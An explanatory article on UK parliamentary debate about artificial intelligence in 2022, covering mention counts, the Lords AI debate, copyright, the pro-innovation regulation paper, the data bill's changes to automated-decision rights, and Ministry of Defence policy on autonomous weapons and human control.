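# Artificial intelligence in UK parliamentary debate during 2022

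## Where and how often Parliament discussed AI in 2022

The UK Parliament has two chambers. Voters elect the 650 members (MPs) of the House of Commons, while most members of the House of Lords (peers) are appointed for life. Both chambers question the government and pass laws. The Conservative Party governed with a Commons majority throughout 2022. Artificial intelligence (AI) broadly means computer systems that do tasks which normally need human intelligence, such as recognising faces or translating between languages. In 2022, members raised AI in debates about many subjects, including policing, weapons, finance, social media and copyright.

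Government policy started from the National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan for investment, wider use of AI across the economy, and rules that would protect the public without putting firms off. Much of the detail followed in 2022. The Ministry of Defence published a Defence AI Strategy on 15 June. On 18 July the government published "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI" (the July paper) and introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the data bill). The Online Safety Bill, on the duties of social media companies, was already before the Commons. Members had made nearly all their 2022 remarks about AI by 30 November, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent prose on request.

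### What each kind of proceeding allows

Hansard is the official report of what members say in both Houses, and it also contains written statements and answers. Remarks about AI can enter Hansard through several kinds of parliamentary business, some of which let members press a minister much harder than others.

Ministers normally use a written statement to put day-to-day government business on the public record, according to the Hansard (2022) index for 1 December. Nobody speaks, asks a question or votes, so members cannot press the minister. A written answer is a little better for the member, who at least chooses the question, but a member who gets an evasive reply can only submit another question and wait. With oral questions in the chamber, the minister knows the first question some days ahead, but the member then asks a follow-up without notice. The whole exchange may last two or three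 minutes.

Longer arguments often take place outside the main chambers. The Commons has a second debating room, Westminster Hall. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page on a website that republishes Hansard, a senior backbencher presides there instead of the Speaker, a minister gives the final speech, and members cannot vote. The Lords have a similar arrangement in Grand Committee, which sits outside their main chamber and holds no votes. In both rooms, a minister has to listen to the criticism and reply at some length.

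Members debate a bill's general principles at second reading. At later stages they propose amendments and can force votes on them, which ministers can lose. A government with a majority wins most of these votes, so members often propose an amendment to get a promise from ministers and then withdraw it.

Select committees, which are small cross-party groups, offer the most sustained questioning. They choose a subject, summon witnesses (including ministers) and publish a report to which the government replies. On 11 October 2022, for example, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence for its inquiry *A creative future* (2022) from the general secretary of the actors' union Equity, the head of the Publishers Association and a specialist in intellectual property law.

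### The year in dates

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The government introduces the Online Safety Bill |
| 25 May | Peers debate AI policy in Grand Committee |
| 15 June | The Ministry of Defence publishes the Defence AI Strategy |
| June | The Intellectual Property Office proposes a copyright exception that would cover AI |
| 7 July | Boris Johnson announces that he will resign as prime minister |
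| 18 July | The government publishes the July paper and introduces the data bill |
| 6 September | Liz Truss becomes prime minister |
| 20 October | Truss announces her resignation; the Commons Science and Technology Committee opens an inquiry into the governance of AI |
| 25 October | Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 December | MPs question a minister about AI and copyright |
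| 20 December | Two MPs read out speeches that ChatGPT wrote |

The UK had three prime ministers in seven weeks, and the turnover delayed legislation. The government had scheduled the data bill's second reading for 5 September, the day Truss won the Conservative leadership, but called it off. The Commons began the report stage of the Online Safety Bill on 12 July and did not resume it until 5 December. George Freeman, the science minister, whose responsibilities included copyright policy, resigned in July and returned in October. The death of Queen Elizabeth II on 8 September also suspended ordinary business for part of this period.

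### Counting the mentions

The best-known measure of parliamentary attention to AI comes from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its researchers search the websites of national legislatures for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives the UK 146 mentions for 2022, third of 81 countries, behind Spain (273) and Canada (211) and just ahead of the United States (138). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) gave the UK 185 mentions for 2021, so the count fell by about a fifth. The total across all 81 countries also fell, from 1,547 to 1,340.

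Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* counted 405 mentions of AI in the UK Parliament in 2023, the most of any country and nearly three times the figure for 2022.

These numbers are mostly consistent. Stanford counted 939 UK mentions from 2016 to 2021. Adding 146 for 2022 and 405 for 2023 gives 1,490, which matches the 2024 edition's total for 2016 to 2023. The 2023 edition's running total of 1,092 is seven more than the sum of 939 and 146. The average from 2016 to 2021 was about 157 mentions a year, so 2022 was an ordinary year, if anything slightly quiet.

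The meaning of "mention" is less clear. The 2023 edition refers in one place to the number of mentions and in another to the number of proceedings that contain one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to count each session once, however often AI came up in it. It describes the effect on earlier totals as minor, but the UK's total for 2016 to 2024 came out at 710, less than half the old total for a shorter period, and Spain took over first place. The figure of 146 is best read as a rough count of search hits, useful mainly for comparison with 2021 and 2023.

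The search phrase also misses many relevant speeches. A peer who says only "AI", or an MP who spends ten minutes on recommendation algorithms, adds nothing to the count, and much of the argument over the Online Safety Bill took that form. The count also includes passing references. Stanford's British example for 2022 is a serious question, but it was asked about a bill on another subject. During the committee stage of the Financial Services and Markets Bill, the Labour MP Dame Angela Eagle asked about "over-automation" and the risk that AI would embed discrimination.

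Researchers on a Finnish-led project used a different method, filtering a collection of British parliamentary speeches for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* reports 1,025 such speeches between 2015 and 21 July 2022, when the collection ends. The number peaked at more than 250 in 2018, when peers debated a major select committee report on AI and the government agreed a £1 billion deal with the industry. The researchers added later debates from Hansard by hand, but only those from 1 December onwards with AI in the title, so their data omits the autumn of 2022.

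Parliament rarely made AI itself the subject of a debate in 2022. The Lords spent an evening in May debating AI policy as a whole. In December, the Commons spent a few minutes on oral questions about AI, and two MPs chose it as their topic in an end-of-term debate.

### The Grand Committee debate of 25 May

On 25 May 2022 peers debated *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, a report published seventeen months earlier, in December 2020. It was a shorter follow-up to a long report on AI that a Lords select committee under Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had published in April 2018. The government replied to the follow-up in February 2021, and the National AI Strategy had overtaken some of its recommendations eight months before the debate.

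The debate ran from 18:02 to 19:48, according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2022). Ten people spoke, including the Labour spokeswoman and the minister. Of the other eight, four had sat on the original select committee. Another, Lord Evans of Weardale, chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which had written its own report on AI, and another, Lord Bilimoria, was president of the CBI, an employers' body.

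The debate also took place while the main chamber was holding the second reading of the Procurement Bill, which would set the rules for how public bodies buy goods and services. Peers interested in how the state buys AI had to choose between the two. Procurement came up in the AI debate too. Clement-Jones complained that the government had guidelines on purchasing AI but had put nothing relevant to them in the bill. Evans wanted the state to use its spending power to push suppliers towards systems whose decisions people can explain.

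Clement-Jones used the old report to review developments since its publication in public trust in the use of data, ethics and regulation, coordination between departments, skills, Britain's international position and autonomous weapons. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the government, promised an AI action plan, a defence strategy that summer and a white paper on AI governance later in the year. The government published the defence strategy three weeks later but did not publish the white paper until March 2023. Clement-Jones thanked him and said that members always want "stronger meat" in reply. The committee then agreed the motion to "take note" of the report, which did not commit the government to any action.

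The debate also included some of the year's few remarks about more advanced AI. About two weeks earlier DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had announced Gato, a single system that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. In his opening minute, Clement-Jones cited "the multipurpose AI which can do 604 functions" as evidence of how fast the field was moving. He did not discuss the possible consequences of such a general system. The only other speaker to mention it was his party colleague Lord McNally, who joked that doing 604 things at once was "a perfect description of my noble friend".

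Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, went further near the end of a speech on autonomous weapons. He warned that such weapons could develop "at a speed that we humans cannot physically keep up with" after the step from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He also quoted General Sir Richard Barrons, a former head of Joint Forces Command, who thought AI "potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons". These are warnings of catastrophe, but Browne was concerned with how armed forces would use the technology, and he gave AGI only one sentence in a speech of about fourteen minutes.

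Nobody answered his point about AGI, including Parkinson, who replied about weapons. The Bishop of Oxford thought that even the best AI came "nowhere near the complexity and wonder of the human mind". Evans complained that the media swung between boosterism and "tales of the apocalypse", and Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, was glad that people had stopped predicting mass unemployment. Most of those present seem to have thought the public needed to get over its alarm about AI.

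### Copyright, and the arrival of ChatGPT

Attention increased in the autumn, before ChatGPT's release. On 20 October the Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into how the UK should govern AI, covering its effects on society and the economy, the case for regulation and the government's proposals. The committee invited written evidence until late November and held its first hearing in January 2023, by which time the public mood had changed.

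MPs were making progress on copyright. In June the Intellectual Property Office, the government body for patents and copyright, had proposed a copyright exception for "text and data mining", which means copying works in bulk so that software can find patterns in them. Developers train AI systems this way, and the exception would have let them do so without permission or a licence from the people who made the works. Soon after the proposal came out, John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, raised the industry's "deep concern" with his successor Nadine Dorries in the Commons.

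The issue came up again in the autumn, when Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat, asked what assessment the culture secretary had made of AI's effect on the intellectual property rights of performers and creative workers. UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2022) listing shows that she submitted the question on 24 November, six days before ChatGPT's release. Labour's John Spellar had a similar question about the text and data mining exception, and the minister, Julia Lopez, answered both together on 1 December.

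Lopez first replied cautiously that the government recognised the industry's concerns and was "reflecting on whether to progress" the proposal in its current form, according to the transcript in *Intellectual Property and Copyright* (2022) on Streetguide, another site that reprints Hansard. Olney pointed out that Lopez had told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee the week before that she was confident the proposal would not go ahead, and asked what the government would do to stop any replacement from harming creative workers. Lopez replied, "I am not convinced of the value of the proposal." She said she had met Freeman the previous day to discuss it and that he was extending the consultation. Spellar asked what she would do to stop the erosion of copyright "for the benefit of the AI giants". She said that Freeman had been sympathetic and would look at the matter again.

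The exchange illustrates how the different proceedings work together. Lopez had made the concession in a select committee, and Olney's supplementary question got it repeated in the Commons, where it was harder to take back. Two months later Freeman conceded fully. UK Music's *Cross party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* (2023) reports that he told a Westminster Hall debate, also Olney's, that "these proposals were not correct". Olney said at the start of that debate that no one had heard of ChatGPT when she applied for it, according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

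AI came up on 20 December in the last Commons debate before Christmas, when members may raise any subject. Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022) records that the Conservative Luke Evans read out several paragraphs that ChatGPT had written when he asked it for a Churchillian speech on the state of the country. He revealed this after Labour's Kevin Brennan interrupted to ask whether a machine had written the speech. Evans argued that existing bodies such as the AI Council were not enough and that Britain needed "a regulator for algorithms and artificial intelligence", which he compared to the medicines regulator. Brennan then read out a ChatGPT speech of his own, on music, and returned to the subject of copyright. He suspected that he and Evans might not be the first MPs to use such a speech, only the first to admit it. The Leader of the House, who manages Commons business,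 replied to the debate, so no technology minister had to respond to either of them.

### What changed in 2023, and Matt Warman's claim

Debates with AI in the title became routine. The Helsinki researchers found 40 such sessions, containing 501 speeches, between 1 December 2022 and 17 April 2024. They also found a cluster of discussion about AI's risks that was absent from their earlier material. MPs debated Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023) in Westminster Hall on 26 April 2023. Mick Whitley, a Labour MP, opened with a passage written by ChatGPT and credited Evans with doing so first. In July, a Lords news page (UK Parliament, 2023) announced an inquiry into large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. A House of Lords Library briefing (2023) prepared peers for a debate later that month on "advanced artificial intelligence" and its risks, a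 subject that had taken up only a sentence or two in May 2022.

The volume is harder to track after 2023, when Stanford's old series ends. Under its new method, the UK was outside the top three countries in 2024, which means it had no more than 123 sessions. A 2026 count comparable with the 146 would need a new search of Hansard using the original method.

Matt Warman, a Conservative who had once been partly responsible for AI as a minister, opened a debate on AI in the Commons chamber on 29 June 2023. He called it extraordinary that the House had "not previously had a general debate on what is the issue of our age", according to the transcript at Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If he was right, the Commons held no general debate on AI in 2022 or any earlier year.

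On 20 October 2021 the Conservative MP Nick Fletcher moved a broad motion in Westminster Hall, that the House had considered "the future impact of artificial intelligence on the economy and society". He talked about driverless cars, lawnmowers, a computer's defeat of a Go champion, and the roughly four million jobs he thought were in danger. Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also shows that the debate was a minor one. Apart from the chair, three people spoke: Fletcher; Jim Shannon of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party, who made one intervention; and Freeman, who replied for the government and remarked towards the end that he could see no opposition members in the room.

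Warman's debate was not the first on AI in the main chamber either. Five weeks earlier, the Labour MP Darren Jones had led a debate on AI regulation in the half-hour slot at the end of the day's business, titled *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (Streetguide, 2023). That slot is reserved for one member and one minister, and other MPs can do little more than interrupt. Warman's claim may still hold for a full debate in the main chamber, open to any MP who wanted to speak.

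## Whether AI needed a law of its own

In 2022 the UK had no law specifically for AI, but existing laws covered some uses of it. Data protection law limited some automated decisions, equality law applied if an AI system discriminated, and the rules for finance and medical devices applied to AI in those fields. The Online Safety Bill would add duties on social media algorithms. Ministers thought existing regulators could manage with laws like these and a set of shared principles. Their critics wanted legal duties that applied in every field, and someone to check that organisations met them.

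### The July paper

The government made its case in the July paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Nadine Dorries, who ran the department at the time, announced the paper in a written statement, recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2022). She credited the success of British AI companies partly to the country's reputation for good regulation, and promised a framework that was "coherent but flexible". She also looked forward to "hearing views from the House", although a written statement gives members no opportunity to respond. DCMS invited comments for ten weeks, until 26 September, and MPs were on their summer break for most of that time.

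DCMS wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, whose risks depend on what people do with them. Software that finds patterns in images can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and a mistake matters far more in the second case. DCMS thought the regulator for each field was best placed to judge such differences. It argued that a central list of risks would treat similar-looking systems too much alike and soon go out of date.

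DCMS saw no need for a full legal definition of AI because it was regulating uses, and it thought the fixed definition in the European Union's draft law was wrong for the UK. Instead, it described two characteristics and left regulators to write more detailed definitions for their own fields. "Adaptiveness" means that a system learns from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. Even its makers may struggle to explain its output, and it can repeat errors in the data. "Autonomy" means that a system can act without a person's continuing control, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. A self-driving car has both characteristics because it learns from driving data and controls its own speed and direction. After a crash, it may therefore be unclear why the car acted as it did and who should pay.

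Regulators would then apply six principles:

- AI should be safe to use.
- It should be technically secure and work as its makers claim.
- It should be transparent and explainable to an appropriate degree. In some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal, regulators might ban decisions that nobody can explain.
- It should be fair. Decisions with a large effect on someone's life, such as those on credit or jobs, should be justifiable and not arbitrary.
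- An identifiable person or company should be legally responsible for the results.
- People should have a way to contest an outcome that affects them.

The principles were non-statutory. Each regulator would decide what "fairness" meant in its field and whether the organisations it oversaw had to act on it. DCMS asked regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first, and said the principles "will not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". It chose this approach because the government could revise principles more quickly and easily than a statute as the technology changed.

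DCMS also told regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". This is sensible for an organisation with few staff and many complaints. But DCMS did not say what made a risk hypothetical, and a harm can be severe even if it has not happened yet. The paper did promise some form of "horizon scanning" for long-term risks, without saying who would do it.

### The start-up example

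DCMS illustrated its plan with an unnamed start-up whose product uses a large language model to automate customer service, sales and advice. The company wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but it is holding back from investing because it does not know which rules would apply and assumes that compliance will be expensive.

Under the proposed framework, the regulators for each of these fields would work out what the six principles required in that field. They would then publish guidance, jointly if possible, on matters such as licences, technical standards and whether the start-up had to name a responsible individual. The start-up could plan its products around this guidance and spend less on lawyers.

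This would probably work best for financial advice, because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can refuse a firm permission to operate. It would be harder for legal advice, because in England and Wales anyone may give general legal advice without a licence, and the law reserves only certain work, such as conducting litigation, to authorised people. The legal regulators would have had little power over the start-up, however they interpreted the principles.

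The start-up also relies on a model that another company trained. DCMS included information about training data among the transparency requirements it suggested, and the start-up might not have that information if a regulator asked for it. DCMS said the principles could apply to "any actor in the AI lifecycle", which would include the model's developer. But a regulator could act only within its existing remit, and no British regulator had a general remit over companies that train language models.

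### The case for binding duties

On 25 May, nearly eight weeks before the July paper, peers had already made many of the arguments for stronger rules. Ministers were then still choosing between sectoral regulation and "horizontal" rules for every field. Lord Clement-Jones told the Grand Committee that "some horizontality across government, business and society is needed", according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament. He was thinking mainly of accountability and transparency. He wanted standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring "enshrined in regulation". He also pointed out that the EU's planned AI Act would reach beyond the EU's borders, so the UK would need to conform to it to some extent anyway.

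His best evidence came from the government's own use of AI. Officials had written an ethics framework for automated decisions in the public sector and a standard for publishing information about algorithms. Clement-Jones found no mechanism to make central or local government comply with either, and little sign of a public register. He said the Home Office appeared to be "still a law unto itself". If public bodies could ignore voluntary standards, there was little reason to expect private companies to follow them.

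The Bishop of Oxford accepted that each field needed its own approach, but thought the government had "a key co-ordinating role" and that no body was yet doing the job. Lord Parkinson, the minister, pointed to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators work together. He said the government was considering whether it needed more coordination and a set of cross-cutting principles. The July paper set out the principles but not the legal duties Clement-Jones wanted.

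In March, the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules?*, its report on new technology in policing and the courts. The committee counted more than 30 bodies and programmes with some role in governing this technology. It called for legislation, a compulsory register of algorithms and a national body to certify new tools. The government rejected these main proposals in its reply that summer.

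The disagreement did not follow party lines. Lord Evans of Weardale, who belonged to no party, said that the Committee on Standards in Public Life had favoured "a dispersed vertical model" in most areas, meaning regulation by sector. He argued that AI would become part of every industry, so each industry's regulator should deal with it as part of normal business. Clement-Jones himself had chaired the 2018 committee that rejected "blanket regulation" and recommended looking for gaps in the existing rules. Baroness Merron, for Labour, warned against developing AI "in a vacuum of regulation" but did not propose a law. Luke Evans, a Conservative, made one of the year's clearest calls for a dedicated regulator in his ChatGPT speech in December.

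Clement-Jones and the ministers therefore disagreed less than it seemed. They agreed that existing regulators should do most of the regulating, but differed on whether those regulators needed common legal duties to enforce.

### The data bill and a refused loan

On the day it published the July paper, the government introduced a data bill that would loosen one of the few existing legal limits on AI decisions. Jeni Tennison later called it the only legislation of that Parliament directly relevant to regulating AI, in a briefing for peers titled *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The Online Safety Bill was also relevant, but the data bill mattered more for decisions about individuals.

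The limit was in Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Law Gazette describes it as a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right did not apply if the person had given explicit consent, the decision was necessary for a contract with them, or the law required or authorised it.

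Suppose a woman applies online for a £5,000 loan. The lender's software scores her income and repayment history and refuses her, and no employee looks at the application. This decision is both solely automated and significant. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, lists the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant decision in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

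Under the old Article 22, the lender needed an exception before it could let the software decide. It could ask for her explicit consent, or show that the automated decision was necessary for entering into the loan contract. It then had to let her put her case, contest the refusal and ask for a human to intervene. If no exception applied, an employee with real authority over the outcome had to take part in the decision.

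Clause 11 of the July 2022 bill would have replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an analysis of the bill by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, the prohibition would have survived only for decisions based on "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Income and repayment history are ordinary personal data, so the lender would no longer have needed an exception. Article 22C would still have allowed the woman to make representations, contest the refusal and ask for human intervention.

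The change might have made little practical difference to this loan, since many lenders could already argue that the contract exception covered them. It would have mattered more where an organisation could not show that automation was necessary, perhaps because it could easily have paid someone to check the refusals. Under the new rule, that organisation could have used the system without first justifying it, as the old rule required, and the person refused would have had to object afterwards.

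Ministers presented the data reforms mainly as a benefit to business. Parkinson told peers in May that they would create "a new pro-growth regime for data" while keeping personal information secure. Lord Holmes, a Conservative backbencher, thought the existing law "probably over-prescriptive". Another argument was that the law needed to be clearer, because organisations disagreed about what it required. The government defended Article 22C more fully in May 2023, when a committee of MPs examined a new version of the bill. The minister said the article would give people information "as soon as is practicable" after a decision, including what they needed to contest it (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2023).

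The Public Law Project, a legal charity, wanted MPs to remove clause 11 and keep Article 22. In their briefing for the charity, Sinclair, Kazim and colleagues (2022) accepted that automation can make decisions quicker and more consistent, but warned of discrimination and "life-altering consequences". They also objected to clauses 7 and 9, which would make it harder for people to find out how organisations use their data. These objections are connected because the woman can contest her refusal effectively only if she can learn what information about her the software used, and clause 7 would have given the lender more grounds to reject her request for it.

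Open Rights Group also called the distinction between types of data irrational, since a decision based on ordinary financial data can be just as damaging as one based on health data. It objected to Article 22D, which would have let a minister amend or remove the safeguards in Article 22C by regulation. Parliament can reject such regulations but almost never does. Open Rights Group counted 17 defeats in 65 years, none of them in the Commons since 1979.

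Later commentary uses different clause numbers. Public Law Project's *How the new data bill waters down protections*, for example, says that clause 12 of a later version would "flip" the presumption against automated decisions.

### The second reading that did not happen

MPs were due to debate this at second reading on 5 September 2022. The government called the debate off after Truss's election as party leader, and the Leader of the House, Mark Spencer, said the delay would "allow Ministers to consider the legislation further" (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

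Thangam Debbonaire, who shadowed Spencer for Labour, complained that a divided government could not proceed even with "a pretty uncontentious Bill". She said the bill "fell well short on ambition" but was supposed to unlock growth, and asked when it would return. She was mocking the government's disorganisation, so the word "uncontentious" is poor evidence of what Labour thought about Article 22. Still, nobody in the exchange mentioned automated decisions. The Public Law Project published its briefing against clause 11 the same day. Jim Shannon said his constituents welcomed the bill because of "conflicting theories" about how to interpret the existing terms.

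The bill had no second reading in 2022. At the Conservative conference that autumn Michelle Donelan, who had replaced Dorries, promised "a truly bespoke, British system of data protection" instead.

### Whether regulators had the powers

DCMS admitted in the July paper that current laws had not been written with AI in mind, so some risks might lack adequate controls. Its examples included the need for clearer explanations of AI decisions, incentives for developers to put safety first, and certainty about who was responsible for what. Non-statutory principles could fill these gaps only if regulators already had the powers to act on them. Ministers and their critics disagreed mainly about whether regulators had those powers.

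According to DCMS, many regulators, "but not all", had powers flexible enough to apply the principles. It gave the example that the ICO can fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine anyone for breaking equality law. If the lender's software refused Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances, the equality regulator could not fine the lender, though the FCA might act under its own rules. A recruitment company with similarly biased software would have no equivalent of the FCA to answer to. DCMS also acknowledged that some regulators lacked the necessary expertise, and suggested that they might share specialists or borrow them from industry and universities.

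DCMS saw no need for legislation "at this stage" but would not rule it out. That position would be hard to defend for long given the gaps DCMS itself described, because a regulator that lacks a power can usually get it only from Parliament. The UK did not necessarily need a single AI law, though. Parliament could, for instance, have given the equality regulator the power to fine without passing general rules on AI.

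### What happened by 2026

The government reintroduced the data bill on 8 March 2023 as the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, with much of it unchanged, according to the House of Commons Library. In committee, Labour tried to add protections for "decision subjects", people affected by automated decisions. According to Parallel Parliament, John Whittingdale, by then the minister, did not accept that they needed a separate category in law. The bill ran out of time when Rishi Sunak called the 2024 general election.

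After Labour won the election, its own Data (Use and Access) Bill made broadly the same change to Article 22. The Public Law Project repeated its objection that people would lose an existing right for all decisions except those using special category data. In January 2025 Clement-Jones argued for extending the rules to "predominantly" automated decisions, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The government held that such decisions already involved meaningful human oversight.

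The bill became law on 19 June 2025. Its main data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, describes the new rule as permission with safeguards. The lender can now let its software refuse the loan without first finding an exception, provided it offers the safeguards in Article 22C.

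The critics won some limits on ministerial powers. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, ministers can add to the safeguards by regulation but cannot amend Article 22C, and both Houses must approve the regulations. Ministers can still decide by regulation what counts as "meaningful human involvement", which determines whether the safeguards apply. The ICO's draft guidance interprets the phrase fairly strictly. The person involved must understand the system, have the authority to change the result and act before the decision takes effect, and occasional spot checks are not enough.

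The white paper of March 2023 kept the July paper's principles, merging safety and security to leave five, and did not make them statutory. Labour promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models but has not introduced a dedicated AI bill.

In September 2026 a committee of MPs and peers found that the gaps remained. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports that existing law applies mainly to the organisations that use AI, and much less to those that design it. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop a release they think too dangerous. The committee called for an AI bill, a single oversight body and stronger rules on automated decisions. Most of this goes well beyond what Clement-Jones asked for in 2022, but it supports his view that existing regulators could not cover everything. The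 government's reply on 20 November again emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Ministers have nevertheless begun to seek powers over the technology itself. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham told the same hearing that international agreement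 should come before a British AI bill, and Business Quarter reports that the government has set no timetable for such a bill.

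## How far humans must control weapons that use AI

On 15 June 2022, a month before the July paper, the Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy, which explained how the armed forces would adopt AI. The ministry's shorter policy statement, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", covered ethics, law and weapons. In May, two peers had called for international limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Ministers and critics agreed that humans must control such weapons, but disagreed about what counts as control and whether a treaty was needed to require it.

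### What the ministry published

Jeremy Quin, the minister for defence procurement, announced both documents in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2022) and placed copies in the Commons Library. He promised a "robust controls framework" for all military AI but did not use the word "weapon" in the statement.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is mostly about reorganising the ministry. The ministry aimed to become, in AI, the "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". Its four objectives were to make itself "AI ready" through training and better data, to adopt AI quickly and widely, to support British AI companies, and to influence how AI develops around the world. One example in the strategy was a military exercise in May 2021, when soldiers tried software that analysed terrain and cut their planning time.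 The ministry also promised to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, however it used AI.

The Ministry of Defence's policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles. Officials developed them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months.

- **Human-centricity:** the ministry must assess how a system affects people, including the targets of military action.
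- **Responsibility:** humans must answer for what a system does, and the ministry must make clear how they control it.
- **Understanding:** people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm and try to reduce them.
- **Reliability:** a system must be demonstrably reliable and secure.

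The principles apply to office software as well as to weapons, and none of them rules out a particular kind of weapon.

### The position on weapons

The ministry did "not rule out" putting AI in weapons, but it said the UK had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not intend to develop any. Baroness Goldie, the defence minister in the Lords, had said the same in January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022).

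This assurance covers only weapons that are "fully" autonomous. The ministry objected to weapons that identify, select and attack targets "without context-appropriate human involvement", so a weapon with the right human involvement is not fully autonomous, even if nobody approves its firing at the time. In her January answer, Goldie said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons, but she immediately went on to describe the safeguards it would apply "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

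The ministry described two forms that context-appropriate human involvement could take. One was real-time supervision, in which a person watches the system and can intervene. The other was "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", meaning limits that people set in advance. The ministry argued that insisting on supervision in every case could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance".

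Its example was a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. At that speed a missile covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so the crew would have less than 18 seconds to stop one detected 30 kilometres away. A sailor might not have time to check the alert and approve a shot. The crew could instead decide beforehand when to switch the system on, which part of the sky it should cover, and what speed and flight path it should treat as an attack. The system would then fire at anything that met those conditions. The ministry would count the crew's earlier decisions as human control.

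The ministry said it would decide the right degree of control case by case. It also said that lawyers review every new weapon for compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain.

The ministry acknowledged that its AI Ethics Advisory Panel had not been involved in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety, though the panel had met three times and helped with the five principles. In August, Goldie nevertheless listed "independent scrutiny and challenge" from the panel among the safeguards on military AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2022). The panel, which could only advise, brought together officials, academics, industry figures and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Its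 chairman was the ministry's own second permanent secretary, one of its most senior officials.

### The critics' case

Lord Browne of Ladyton made the fullest case against autonomous weapons before the policy came out. On 18 May, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Queen's Speech Debate* (2022), he complained that the government had still not published the defence AI strategy it had promised more than a year earlier. He made many of the same arguments at greater length in the Grand Committee debate a week later.

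Browne thought nobody had settled who would be accountable when a machine decided to kill. He said the laws of war "were not designed to cope with such situations" and could not control future autonomous weapons on their own. He compared the problem to the Post Office scandal. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had often reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. Since 1999, courts had presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. By Browne's count, the Post Office prosecuted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, based on Horizon's data. He wanted the opposite presumption for lethal machines, "or meaningful human control".

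The comparison is useful, although Horizon was not AI and people made the decisions. Prosecutors brought cases and courts convicted defendants wrongly because they trusted the software. A sailor who approves every shot might make the same mistake, so Browne's example also casts some doubt on real-time supervision as a safeguard.

Browne wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Without one, he said, somebody would inevitably use such weapons against British citizens or soldiers. He also thought clear rules would help industry, and cited German engineering leaders who had asked that week for tighter regulation because they could not be expected to decide for themselves what the limits should be. But the countries he feared might not sign a ban, or might ignore it. The Ministry of Defence expected adversaries to use AI in ways that Britain would find unacceptable, and saw this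 as a reason to develop its own systems quickly.

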